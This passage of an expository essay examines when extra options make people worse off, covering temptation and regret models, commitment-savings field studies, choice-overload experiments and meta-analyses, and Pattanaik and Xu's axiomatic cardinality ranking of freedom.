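The night cashier and Velleman's patient can be worse off for having an option even if they choose perfectly. Options also hurt people in more ordinary ways. People crave things they think they shouldn't have, regret choices that turned out badly, and make mistakes that anyone who knew them could have predicted. Indirect utility leaves all of this out because it assumes a chooser who takes the best option without temptation or regret.

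### The cost of resisting

Someone trying to eat well may pick a restaurant that serves no cake, even if she is sure she would order the salad anyway. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model in which this makes sense. Each option x has two values. The first, u(x), is how good the person judges it to be when she isn't tempted, say in the morning before she is hungry. The second, v(x), is how tempting it is at lunchtime. A menu A is then worth

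U(A) = the largest u(x) + v(x) among all x in A, minus the largest v(y) among all y in A.

She eats the item with the largest sum of u and v, a compromise between judgement and craving. The amount subtracted depends on the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not she eats it.

Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and cake has u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | What she eats | What the menu is worth |
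|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | (10 + 0) − 0 = 10 |
| Cake only | Cake | (4 + 5) − 5 = 4 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | (10 + 0) − 5 = 5 |

When both are on the menu, she still eats the salad because 10 is more than 9, but resisting the cake halves the value of her lunch. Monotonicity therefore fails even though she makes no mistake.

If the cake were more tempting, resisting it would lower the menu's value further, until she gave in. With v = 7 the cake's sum is 11, so she eats it, and the menu is worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as if the restaurant served only cake. Adding the cake can therefore lower the menu's value by at most 6, the gap between salad and cake in her considered judgement.

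The effect of temptation depends only on the most tempting option on the menu. Adding a fruit tart with u = 5 and v = 3 leaves the menu's value at 5, and so does adding ten of them. Gul and Pesendorfer recognised that temptations might add up, or that a longer menu might make them harder to resist, but left this out to stay close to the standard model. An extra treat can even help if the menu already has a stronger temptation. If the restaurant adds yoghurt with u = 9 and v = 3 to the menu with cake, she eats that instead, and the menu's value rises from 5 to 7. Adding the same yoghurt to a salad-only menu would lower its value from 10 to 9.

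### Do people want temptations removed?

In older models, which began with the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, people's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, so a person wants the cake gone only if she expects to eat it. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner may want it gone even though she expects to refuse it. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) ran a laboratory experiment to find out whether people like this diner exist.

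Participants earned money in a tedious attention task. The temptation was to give up some of it to read a strange personal story by someone else in the room. Between 23 and 36 percent, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked having no access to the story first, having the choice second, and being given the story for certain last. Only 2.5 percent had the preferences that older models predict for people who want to restrict themselves. A random mechanism then gave some participants the choice they had hoped to avoid. Only one person with the first ranking read the story, compared with over 20 percent of the other participants.

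Toussaert had also asked these people what they expected to do, and nearly all of them predicted that they would resist, so fear of sometimes giving in probably doesn't explain why they wanted the story gone. Participants did worse at the task when they could read the story, which she treats as suggestive evidence that resisting takes effort. If she is right, counting only the people who give in understates the harm a temptation does. A smoking ban could help former smokers who never relapse, because they would have less to resist, while a tobacco tax would do little for them because they don't buy tobacco.

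*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field study with higher stakes. A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they chose, with exceptions for emergencies such as illness. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, yet 202 clients (28.4 percent) opened it. Almost half of them were saving for Christmas or another celebration, and 167 also paid a small fee for a locked money box that only the bank could open.

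After twelve months, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, than in a control group. That difference amounted to 411 pesos, or about $8. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from naming a savings goal rather than from the lock. Larger savings also don't prove that people were better off. Still, more than a quarter of the clients offered the account accepted its restriction, which nobody should want according to the standard argument.

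The locked account was itself an extra option, and such options can also do harm. Anett John ran a later experiment in the Philippines with 913 people, some of whom could sign up to save in regular instalments. Those who signed up chose their own plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too small to keep them saving. In the same experiment, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 27 percent accepted the instalment plan and 42 percent accepted an account that only restricted withdrawals.

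### Anticipating regret

A person with perfect self-control may still want fewer options if she doesn't know how her choice will turn out. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) gives the example of a diner booking a restaurant. She can't tell which dish she will enjoy more, and the two possibilities below are equally likely.

| Dish | If beef suits her better | If chicken suits her better | Average |
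|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

Her regret is K times the difference between the best dish available and the one she ate, where K measures how strongly she feels regret. A menu is worth the highest average she can get after subtracting regret. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3, since there is nothing else to order. At a restaurant that serves both, she should still order beef, but half the time chicken would have been better by 2. Her regret is 2K in those cases and K on average, so the menu is worth 3 − K. If K is more than 0.5, she would rather go to a restaurant that serves only chicken, even though she expects beef to be better on average.

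Sarver accepts that she might also regret booking the restaurant that had no chicken. In an extended version of the model, the more strongly she would regret her choice of restaurant, the less she gains by picking the one with the shorter menu. This limits how much people can reduce regret by restricting their options, because they can also regret the restriction.

Regret, unlike temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, can grow with the number of options. Take a renter who has to sign for one of several flats without viewing any of them, and who later hears how all the others turned out. As before, each flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Whichever she picks is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of n flats is worth n/(n+1), so her expected result is

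0.5 − K × (n/(n+1) − 0.5).

With K = 0.4, one flat gives 0.50, three give 0.40 and thirty give about 0.31. The first two extra flats do slightly more harm than the next twenty-seven. The result can't fall below 0.30, however long the list, because she compares her flat only with the best of the others. This renter is unusual in having no idea which flats are good. If she could tell even roughly, a longer list would improve her choice as well as adding to her regret.

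Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, added regret to models of people searching through options and found a threshold beyond which more options leave them worse off. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, use Sarver's calculation to explain why people might fall back on the default when they have many options. They assume that people anticipate regret about options they actively choose but not about the default. If the renter values staying where she is at 0.35, she would move when offered three flats but stay when offered thirty. Whether people behave like this is a question for the experiments on choice overload.

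Regret and temptation can be hard to tell apart. The values in the salad and cake example would equally fit a diner who feels no craving but expects to wish afterwards that she had ordered the cake. Sarver proves that if the strength of regret can vary with how things turn out, no ranking of menus can separate the two explanations in cases like this. Seeing what she orders doesn't help either, so someone would have to ask her. The answer matters because a tempted diner needs the cake out of sight while she is ordering, whereas a regretful one needs to avoid hearing later how good it was.

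### Helping someone who will choose badly

In *Harmful Options*, first published in December 2008, Yudkowsky thinks an ideally rational agent shouldn't regret being given another option, and that if it does, something is wrong with the way it chooses. A bounded agent, one with limited computing power, also has to spend effort on choosing. Human beings have to spend that effort too, but they also often choose badly and suffer from temptation, regret and weakness of will.

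He illustrates the point about human beings by interrupting the post to ask whether the reader would like to finish it or watch a "surprising video". The link led to a Rick Astley song, a standard internet prank. One commenter objected that the trick would work on an ideal agent too, since it makes an option look better than it is. The commenter is right. Better information is enough to protect someone who has been misled, but a person who knows all about the cake and eats it anyway is making a different kind of mistake and needs some other kind of help.

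Yudkowsky also argues that an option can do harm even when nobody takes it. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy straight to the goal. A player who refuses to use it may still enjoy the game less, knowing that each fight is unnecessary. He also recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or were never offered one. Attempts to repeat such experiments have since had mixed results, so the corridor is probably the better example.

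People can also make predictable mistakes without craving anything. *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension of Patient Choice?* (Stanners, 2017) describes three weaknesses of character that can make a new option dangerous: a weak will, too low an opinion of oneself, and too little confidence in one's own judgement. A patient who wants to live but thinks he isn't worth the trouble might ask for assisted suicide once it becomes available. He would be making a mistake, whereas Velleman's patient may be right to accept the offer because it has changed his situation.

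Other people may be able to foresee a predictable mistake. Stanners lists seven harms that Dworkin attributed to added options, and the last concerns paternalism, or restricting people's options for their own good. Yudkowsky imagines a helper that understands people well enough to know what they will choose, and asks whether it is kind for it to offer them a choice they will certainly get wrong. He thinks the helper has to ask this question, and that even a choice the person would get right may do some harm. But he doesn't conclude that the helper should decide everything, since a life without choices would be like a game that plays itself, and he doesn't recommend that governments ban temptations.

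The obvious objection is that very few helpers are that good. The first comment under the post asks whom you would trust to remove your choices, and whether someone you didn't trust could be justified in doing it. A reply says that adults are very rarely justified in removing options from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are an exception because they know far more than their children, usually care about them, and draw on long human experience of raising children this way. Strangers, companies and governments seldom meet all three conditions. Another commenter hoped that people could at least trust themselves to limit their own options. The Philippine bank clients who locked up their savings had some success, but the defaults in John's study show that people also misjudge their own weaknesses.

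Even a helper who predicts perfectly faces a further difficulty. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the morning's judgement as the one that counts, which is reasonable for lunch. But a trainee accountant who has planned her career carefully and then gets an offer to tour with a band may be about to throw away her plans or to find out that they were the wrong ones. Wall agrees that an enticing option can make it harder for people to live on their own terms, even as it adds to the number and variety of their options. He adds that people also have an interest in meeting new ways of living that may lead them to revise their plans, and some of those will be enticing. A helper who removed every option that conflicted with the accountant's plans would protect her from temptation but would also prevent her from changing her mind for good reasons.

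### One bad option or too many options

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, taking the cake off the menu would help, while taking away ten tarts would achieve nothing. The temptation is therefore a reason to deal with the cake, not to shorten the menu in general. By contrast, when a renter regrets her choice from thirty flats, no single flat causes the regret, and removing one at random would make almost no difference.

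Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, draws a similar distinction about benefits. A new treatment for vertigo has specific value because it helps people with vertigo. More choice in general has non-specific value, just as money is worth having before you know what you will want to buy. Schmidt argues that societies should go on expanding choice far beyond what well-off people in rich countries have now, while admitting that some options are bad for the people who have them. He notes that such options typically reduce the freedom a person can expect over her lifetime. An addictive drug, for instance, adds an option today but may leave its user with far fewer in ten years.

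Yudkowsky's own examples include both kinds of harm. The corridor alone spoils the game, and the designers could fix the problem by walling it up. His argument about desserts depends on the number of options. Someone who picks one dessert from fourteen passes up thirteen, and since people feel losses more keenly than gains, he expects them to be happier choosing from two. But a diner who can eat only one dessert has lost, at most, the chance to eat the best of the others. If that is the only loss she feels, as in Sarver's model, fourteen desserts aren't thirteen times as bad as two. One reader of the post reported often enjoying choices most when there were many options and most of them were bad, because it felt rewarding to pick one that was clearly right.

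One way to tell whether the harm comes from a particular option or from the number of options is to replace the suspect option with a harmless one and keep the list the same length. Suppose the restaurant swaps the cake for a second salad. If the diner is then happy, the cake was the problem. If she is still unhappy, and feels better only when the menu gets shorter, there were too many options.

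## What experiments on choice overload have found

Models of effort, temptation and regret can explain how a longer list might leave someone worse off, but not how often it does. Since 2000, psychologists and economists have tried to find out by offering some people a short list and others a long list of similar options. They are testing the choice overload hypothesis, which is that having more options makes people less likely to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose.

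### Jams and chocolates

The hypothesis became famous through experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes the two best-known ones. In the first, Iyengar and Lepper put a tasting table with either 24 or 6 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The table with 24 jams attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who saw 6.

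Shoppers decided for themselves whether to stop, so the two groups may have differed. The larger display could have drawn more people who wanted to look at jam but not buy any. But to explain the whole gap, it would have had to attract about nine of these people for every ordinary shopper.

The second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which selection each participant saw. Participants chose from either 6 exotic chocolates or 30. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among those who chose from 6. At the end, participants could take their payment as money or as a box of chocolates. Only 12 percent of those who had seen 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48 percent of those who had seen 6.

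The psychologist Barry Schwartz gave these findings a name in his 2004 book *The Paradox of Choice*. As an empirical claim, the paradox is that large selections attract people but then put them off choosing or leave them less happy with what they chose. Some separate evidence supports the first part, that large selections attract people. *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* (Savage, 2024) describes a set of studies from 2003 in which people tended to prefer an option that came with a further choice, even when the extra alternative was plainly worse, such as an equal chance of winning a smaller prize. Two researchers planned to repeat those studies with about 1,000 people. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the second part, which is choice overload.

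### An average close to zero

To compare experiments that measured different things, researchers use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Here, a positive number means overload and a negative one means that people did better with more options. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect was 0.77 in the jam experiment and 0.88 in the chocolate experiment.

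Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found an effect size of 0.02. Greifeneder repeated the chocolate experiment in a laboratory and found no reliable difference between small and large selections. An attempt with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect. Both researchers noted small differences in procedure and culture from the original experiments. Culture seems an unlikely explanation, though, because closely matched experiments in Germany and the United States gave similar results.

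Scheibehenne and colleagues then gathered every experiment they could find, published or not, that varied the number of options. They found 50 from 2000 to 2009. Some tested several groups separately, so there were 63 results from 5,036 people. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so a large average effect in either direction is very unlikely. Seven experiments had reported only that the difference wasn't significant, so Scheibehenne and colleagues assumed an effect of zero for these. Even if each had found a moderate effect, the average would have moved by only a few hundredths.

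An average of zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that it helps some people and hurts others. In the review, heterogeneity was 68 percent, meaning that about two-thirds of the variation in results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.35, so true effects of that size, in either direction, would not be unusual. But a few extreme results produced most of this variation. Without the six highest and the six lowest, heterogeneity fell to 22 percent and the mean stayed at zero.

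The review also looked for features that could predict the results. People who knew the product well or already had clear preferences did better with more options, by 0.50 compared with everyone else. Experiments that measured how much people consumed also favoured large sets, by 0.87, mainly because people ate more jelly beans when there was more variety, which doesn't show that they were better off. It made no difference whether the choice was real or hypothetical, whether the researchers measured satisfaction or the decision to choose, or how many options the large set had. The review found no condition that reliably produced overload.

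If choice overload were common, shops could often sell more by stocking fewer products. In studies of actual sales, cutting the range increased sales in a few cases, but in many others it reduced them or made no difference.

### What journals publish

Experiments published in journals showed more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27, and later experiments showed less than earlier ones, by 0.05 a year. Both patterns are what one would expect if a surprising finding, such as the jam experiment's, is easy to publish at first and weaker results follow.

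P-curve is a method for checking whether a set of published findings reflects more than selective publication. Journals mostly print results with a p value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. If there is no real effect, the p values of these results should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as below 0.01. If there is a real effect, very low p values should be much more common.

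A p-curve analysis of the experiments in the 2010 review separated results that pointed towards overload from those that favoured larger sets. Of the 23 that pointed towards overload, 13 were significant, but only two had p values below 0.01, about as many as one would expect if there were no effect. Of the 31 that favoured larger sets, seven were significant, four of them with p values below 0.01. Even among only the experiments that seemed to find overload, the best estimate of the effect is about 0.07 after correction for selective publication.

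The p-curve estimate is based on only thirteen results, and its margin of error includes effects large enough to matter in practice. The method also tends to underestimate effects when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The p-curve result therefore means that the number of published demonstrations is weaker evidence for choice overload than it seems, but it doesn't show that overload is a myth.

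### Why the reviews disagree

A later review, *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), covered 99 results from 7,202 people and found more support for choice overload. Overload was more likely when the set of options was complex, the decision task was difficult, people were unsure of their own preferences, or they wanted to decide with little effort. With these four factors taken into account, the overall effect was significant.

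The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Many of these experiments have one condition designed to produce overload and another designed to prevent it. In one experiment on chocolates, the effect was 0.72 for people with no clear idea of their ideal chocolate and −0.36 for people who had one. Their average, 0.18, describes neither group. The average across all experiments therefore depends on how often researchers chose to study each kind of person. However, a review of overload where theory predicts it still relies on the same literature. If journals have favoured experiments that found the predicted effect, the four factors may look more powerful than they are.

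*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) offers an explanation for the disagreement. If overload exists, satisfaction must first rise with the number of options and then fall, because nearly everyone prefers two options to one. An experiment that compares only two list sizes can't reveal this curve. Suppose an experiment compares 6 options with 24, the ideal number is 10 for newcomers and 20 for experienced buyers, and satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. The short list is 4 options away from the newcomers' ideal and the long list is 14 away, so newcomers are happier with the short list. For experienced buyers the distances are reversed, so they are happier with the long list by the same amount. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, even though a list of 50 would be too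 long for both.

To test this idea, Zhang and Xu looked at how much results varied across past experiments, using data mostly from the 2015 review. If people differed only in how strongly they reacted to the number of options, results should vary least in experiments near the ideal number, where the curve is flat. If people differed in their ideal number, results should vary most there, because the same two set sizes would be too large for some people and too small for others. Zhang and Xu sorted the results by the midpoint between the two set sizes each experiment compared, and found that results varied most at midpoints of 10 to 12. Their mathematical models could produce this pattern only if overload was real and the ideal number varied from person to person.

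The argument is ingenious but indirect. Experiments designed to get opposite effects from two groups will also produce widely scattered results, and some of the best known compared 4 chocolates with 16, a midpoint of 10. The pattern held when Zhang and Xu left out any single study, but several similar studies together could still have produced it.

A more direct test is to offer many different numbers of options in the same experiment. Moser and colleagues did this with 611 people in an online chocolate shop that displayed between 12 and 72 chocolates. Satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50, but the decline after that was not statistically significant in standard tests. If the peak is real, the 24 jams in the jam study may not have been a large selection.

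### Counting people who choose nothing

Many experiments measure choice overload by comparing how often people choose nothing from a small set and from a large one. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026) argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* that this comparison can easily miss overload. A larger set is more likely to contain something a person wants, so people who choose well should choose nothing less often when the set is larger. If they choose nothing equally often from both sets, overload may be offsetting the benefit of the extra options, but under the usual test this result counts as no overload.

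The usual test for choice overload, which checks whether sales fall when options are added, can miss a large effect. In the jam experiment, Dean and colleagues put the share of shoppers who bought from the 6 jams at 12 percent, apparently because they include people who walked past without stopping. If a shopper is equally likely to want each jam, and wanting one doesn't affect the chance of wanting another, then 24 jams are like four tables of 6. The probability that a shopper finds nothing at any of them is 0.88 to the fourth power, or about 0.60, so 40 percent should buy. (Starting from 30 percent instead of 12, the expected figure would be 76 percent.) If only 15 percent bought, the usual test would show that more choice had increased sales, even though something had stopped more than half of the expected buyers. Dean and colleagues admit that the assumption is a strong one, and it fails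 for someone who dislikes jam and won't buy any of the 24.

An experiment can also miss overload because of which options are in the small set. Suppose 23 of the jams are gooseberry, which one person in ten likes, and the last is strawberry, which everyone likes. If the small table has only gooseberry, 10 percent of shoppers will buy from it. Without overload, every shopper would buy from the large table. If overload stopped nine in ten of them from choosing, 10 percent would still buy, the same as at the small table.

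One way to test for choice overload is to observe choices from many subsets of the large set. The simplest version of the test checks whether people are more likely to choose nothing when offered the full set than when offered one of its subsets. A stricter version checks whether all the choices could have come from people with fixed preferences. Suppose 20 percent of people buy when only jam A is on offer, and the same is true for B and for C. With any two on offer, 40 percent buy. If preferences are fixed, the people who like A, B and C must be three separate groups, since any overlap would have kept the figure below 40. At least 60 percent should therefore buy when all three are on offer. If only 50 percent do, the simple version doesn't detect overload, because 50 is more than 40, but the stricter version does.

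Dean and colleagues tested both versions on 1,832 people recruited online. Participants could keep a default of 7 points, each worth 50 cents, or switch to another option written as a sum in words, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven". Of the twelve sums, two were worth more than 7 points, one was worth exactly 7 and nine were worth less. Each person faced the full set of twelve sums, as well as nine small sets of one or two sums each.

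People kept the default 22 percent of the time with the full set and 71 percent of the time, on average, with the small ones. Most of the small sets had nothing better than the default, so people were right to keep it, but by the usual comparison this counts as more options making people much more willing to choose. In 15 of the 78 small sets, people kept the default significantly less often than they did with the full set, and five of these differences remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. A better sum was presumably easy to spot in these sets. Those better sums were all in the full set too, where some people missed them or didn't look. Under the stricter version of the test, fixed preferences could explain people keeping the default in the full set at most about 10 percent of the time, less than half the observed 22 percent. The stricter version also found signs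 of overload in sets with only two sums and the default.

The researchers designed the task to cause overload, so the result doesn't show how common overload is elsewhere. When they applied their test to another group's experiment on lotteries, in which the default was obviously bad, they found no overload. Keeping the default too often also doesn't prove that people were worse off, because someone who would rather not add up twelve sums for $1.50 may be making a sensible decision about effort. And most participants probably earned more from the full set than they would have from a small set picked at random. The experiment shows only that the full set did worse than a well-chosen small one, but that is useful to anybody who has to decide what to put on a list.

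### The person, the task and the display

Experimental results are more consistent about which conditions cause overload than about how common it is. The table lists effect sizes from the 2010 review for experiments that compared a harder version of a choice with an easier one.

| Options | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | No clear idea of the ideal chocolate: 0.72 | A clear idea of it: −0.36 |
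| Coffees | Unfamiliar with coffee: 0.64 | Familiar with coffee: 0.09 |
| Pencils | Six features described: 0.81 | One feature described: −0.12 |
| MP3 players | Nine features described: 0.54 | Four features described: −0.28 |
| Chocolates | Under time pressure: 1.21 | No time pressure: 0.08 |
| Jelly beans | Pick one, then decide whether to buy: 0.22 | Decide whether to buy, then pick: −0.67 |

Most of these experiments were small. Only 21 people chose chocolates under time pressure, for example, so the figure of 1.21 is very uncertain. But the differences are all in the expected direction, and other experiments support several of them.

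Knowing what you want is the best-supported protection against choice overload. A shopper who came in for apricot jam can ignore the other 23 jams. Iyengar and Lepper used exotic products for this reason, so their results apply best to people buying something for the first time.

Personality has been little help in predicting who experiences choice overload. Schwartz and colleagues distinguished maximisers, who search for the best option available, from satisficers, who stop at one that is good enough. Scheibehenne and colleagues list four studies that tested whether maximisers are more prone to overload. None established that they are, though one would expect it because maximisers keep searching after finding a good enough option. Maximisers do tend to be less satisfied with what they choose.

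The task can contribute to overload when it makes careful comparison necessary but difficult. Time pressure can have this effect, and one experiment on charities also found overload when people knew they would have to justify their choice, which supports Dworkin's point about the burden of responsibility. The order of decisions may matter too. People who first decide whether to buy anything tend to judge the selection as a whole, and a large selection looks attractive. People who first pick an item have to compare it with the others, and the best few in a large selection are often hard to tell apart.

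The amount people have to read about each option seems to matter at least as much as the number of options. Thirty pencils that differ in one feature are easy to choose from, but thirty that differ in six involve 180 pieces of information. Sorting options into categories also helps. In the experiment on coffees, a larger selection lowered satisfaction only when the researchers hadn't sorted it. But a lack of categories isn't enough to cause overload, since most experiments that found no overload also used unsorted options. Overload is also unlikely when one option is clearly better than the rest.

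A renter is most at risk of choice overload when they are new to the city, have to pick from thirty unsorted listings with a dozen details each by five o'clock, and then have to explain the decision to a partner. A renter who knows the streets and wants two bedrooms near the station will probably be glad to have all thirty.

### Outside the shop

Most of what researchers know about choice overload comes from studies of sweets, drinks and small household goods, but Iyengar and Lepper also found that students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Iyengar and two other researchers found that American employees were less likely to join a company pension plan when it offered more funds. They compared existing plans rather than assigning them at random, so the companies with many funds may have differed in other ways.

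Two preregistered experiments from 2025 tested choices with more at stake. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues offered 652 people, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, a choice of 1, 4 or 16 short mental health exercises, such as mindful breathing or writing a kind letter to oneself, which they could also decline. About 25 percent took up an exercise when offered 1, 51 percent when offered 4 and 56 percent when offered 16. The difference between 4 and 16 could have been due to chance. People offered 16 were also more satisfied with their decision than people offered 1, though no more satisfied with the exercise they did.

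Anxious participants who chose from sixteen exercises tended to like their exercise more and to report more improvement than those who chose from a short list. The researchers had expected the opposite, because anxiety uses up attention and an earlier study had found that anxious people put off choosing from larger sets. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so they are only suggestive, but they do not support the idea that an app should hide options from distressed users.

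Dean and colleagues' argument applies here too. If each exercise appeals to 25 percent of people, and each person's reactions to different exercises are unrelated, then 68 percent of people should like at least one of four exercises, and 99 percent should like at least one of sixteen. The actual figures were much lower. Some participants surely didn't want to do any exercise, which could account for the whole shortfall, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a few found sixteen too many.

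Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave 2,248 people £2.50 in each round of an experiment and let them donate any part of it to real British charities. Offering more charities increased the average gift of £1.59 by about 4p, and letting people split a gift between several charities increased it by about 23p. (The paper also gives both effects in experimental tokens. Those figures are larger when converted to money, but splitting gifts still has the larger effect.) A longer list made donors more satisfied but also more regretful, and they found the decision harder. Yeganloo and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that donors usually have too few options, a hypothesis they had not preregistered.

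Letting donors split a gift also enlarges the option set, because every way of dividing the money is a separate option. It adds far more options than a longer list of charities does, yet it raised gifts by more and had no significant effect on regret. Donors could ignore nearly all of the possible divisions without reading anything, and they no longer had to reject one good cause to help another. This suggests that the burden comes more from having to study alternatives and give them up than from their number.

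Other studies of giving have had conflicting results. On an Indonesian donation website, where donors chose among individual people shown with photographs and life stories, gifts were highest with 3 recipients, lower with 8 and lower still with 10. Another study tested 16 list lengths and found no effect on whether people gave. A third found that people were least likely to give with a medium number of options, the opposite of the curve Zhang and Xu describe. Two experiments on volunteering found choice overload.

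Decisions with lasting consequences are much harder to study. A typical experiment ends within half an hour, and a person who chooses nothing counts as overloaded even if they would have gone home, thought about it and chosen well the next day. Such an experiment also can't show whether someone who picked a flat, a treatment or a course from a long list is still content with it a year later. Yeung and colleagues tried to follow their participants for just two weeks after the first session, and gave each of them access to the same number of exercises as before. Fewer than 15 percent did any further exercises, and the researchers had fewer than 100 usable responses, too few to analyse how the longer list had worked out.

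## Ranking sets of options by counting them

The experiments on choice overload measured whether people chose and how satisfied they were, but not how free they were. Someone who was unhappy choosing from thirty chocolates may still have had more freedom than someone who was content choosing from six. Comparing the freedom that option sets offer requires a way to rank them, and the simplest is to count their options. Under the cardinality rule, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if it has at least as many options.

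Few people who thought about it would propose ranking sets of options by counting them. The rule still became the starting point for the economic literature on measuring freedom, because Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that it follows from three conditions that are each hard to deny.

### Three axioms

Their method is axiomatic. They wrote down conditions, called axioms, that a sensible ranking should meet, and worked out which rankings meet all of them. If only one ranking does, anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the axioms.

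Write A ≽ B if option set A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same amount. Curly brackets list the members of a set, and A ∪ {z} is A with option z added. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed these axioms for finite sets:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom | {x} ~ {y} |
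| Second option | Two distinct options offer more freedom than one of them alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} |
| Independence | Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their order | A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for any z in neither A nor B |

The reason for the no-choice axiom is that a person with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. They also required the ranking to be transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Their theorem is that a transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is the cardinality rule. These conditions imply that any two sets can be compared, so the theorem doesn't need to assume it.

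### The proof

The cardinality rule satisfies the axioms because all one-member sets are the same size, a two-member set is larger than a one-member set, and adding a member to each of two sets doesn't change which is larger. It is harder to show that no other ranking satisfies them. The proof here is a slightly shortened version of the one Barberà and colleagues give.

The axioms imply that the pairs of flats {canal, station} and {garden, houseboat} tie. The no-choice axiom gives {canal} ~ {garden}, so by independence, adding the station flat to both gives {canal, station} ~ {garden, station}. The no-choice axiom also gives {station} ~ {houseboat}, and adding the garden flat to both gives {garden, station} ~ {garden, houseboat}. Both pairs tie with {garden, station}, so by transitivity they tie with each other.

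We can use a mixed set in the same way for larger sets. We already know that all sets with one member tie. Suppose that all sets with n members tie, and take any two different sets A and B with n + 1 members each.

If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves sets with n members each, so those sets tie. By independence, adding the option back preserves the tie, so A ~ B.

If A and B share nothing, we can form a set C by replacing one member of B with an option a from A. C has n + 1 members and shares a with A, so C ~ A by the previous step. C also shares its other members with B, so C ~ B. By transitivity, A ~ B. Since sets of one tie, sets of two tie, then sets of three, and so on up to any size.

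Now suppose A has more members than B. Let F be a subset of A with as many members as B, so that F ~ B. For any option f in F and any option g in A but not in F, the second-option axiom gives {f, g} ≻ {f}. By independence, adding the other members of F to both sides, one at a time, preserves the order, so F ∪ {g} ≻ F. Repeating this for each option in A that is still missing gives A ≻ F. Since F ~ B, it follows that A ≻ B. In the smallest case, {garden, houseboat} ≻ {garden} ~ {canal}, so two flats offer more freedom than any one flat.

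The proof never mentions what the flats are like, so it would work just as well if the houseboat were sinking.

### Why the authors were unhappy with it

Pattanaik and Xu called the rule they had derived "naive". Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. An ordinary impossibility theorem shows that no ranking can meet a list of attractive conditions. One ranking does meet Pattanaik and Xu's conditions, but they found it so implausible that they concluded at least one of the conditions had to be dropped.

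Barberà and colleagues describe the work of one defender of counting, the philosopher Hillel Steiner. He took a list of actions and divided the number a person is free to do by the total. A renter who can take three of the ten flats in a neighbourhood would score 0.3. As long as the list stays the same, this score ranks option sets exactly as the cardinality rule does, so it faces the same objections.

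### Near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu's own counterexample is about transport. The no-choice axiom implies that someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both can also use a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free. But a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours.

The example uses two axioms, so either could be at fault. Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence, because it ignores how similar the new option is to those already in each set. The red car is nearly a duplicate of the blue one but very different from the train. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, quote a much older version of this point from Thomas Aquinas. He accepted that an angel is more valuable than a stone but denied that two angels must be more valuable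 than an angel and a stone.

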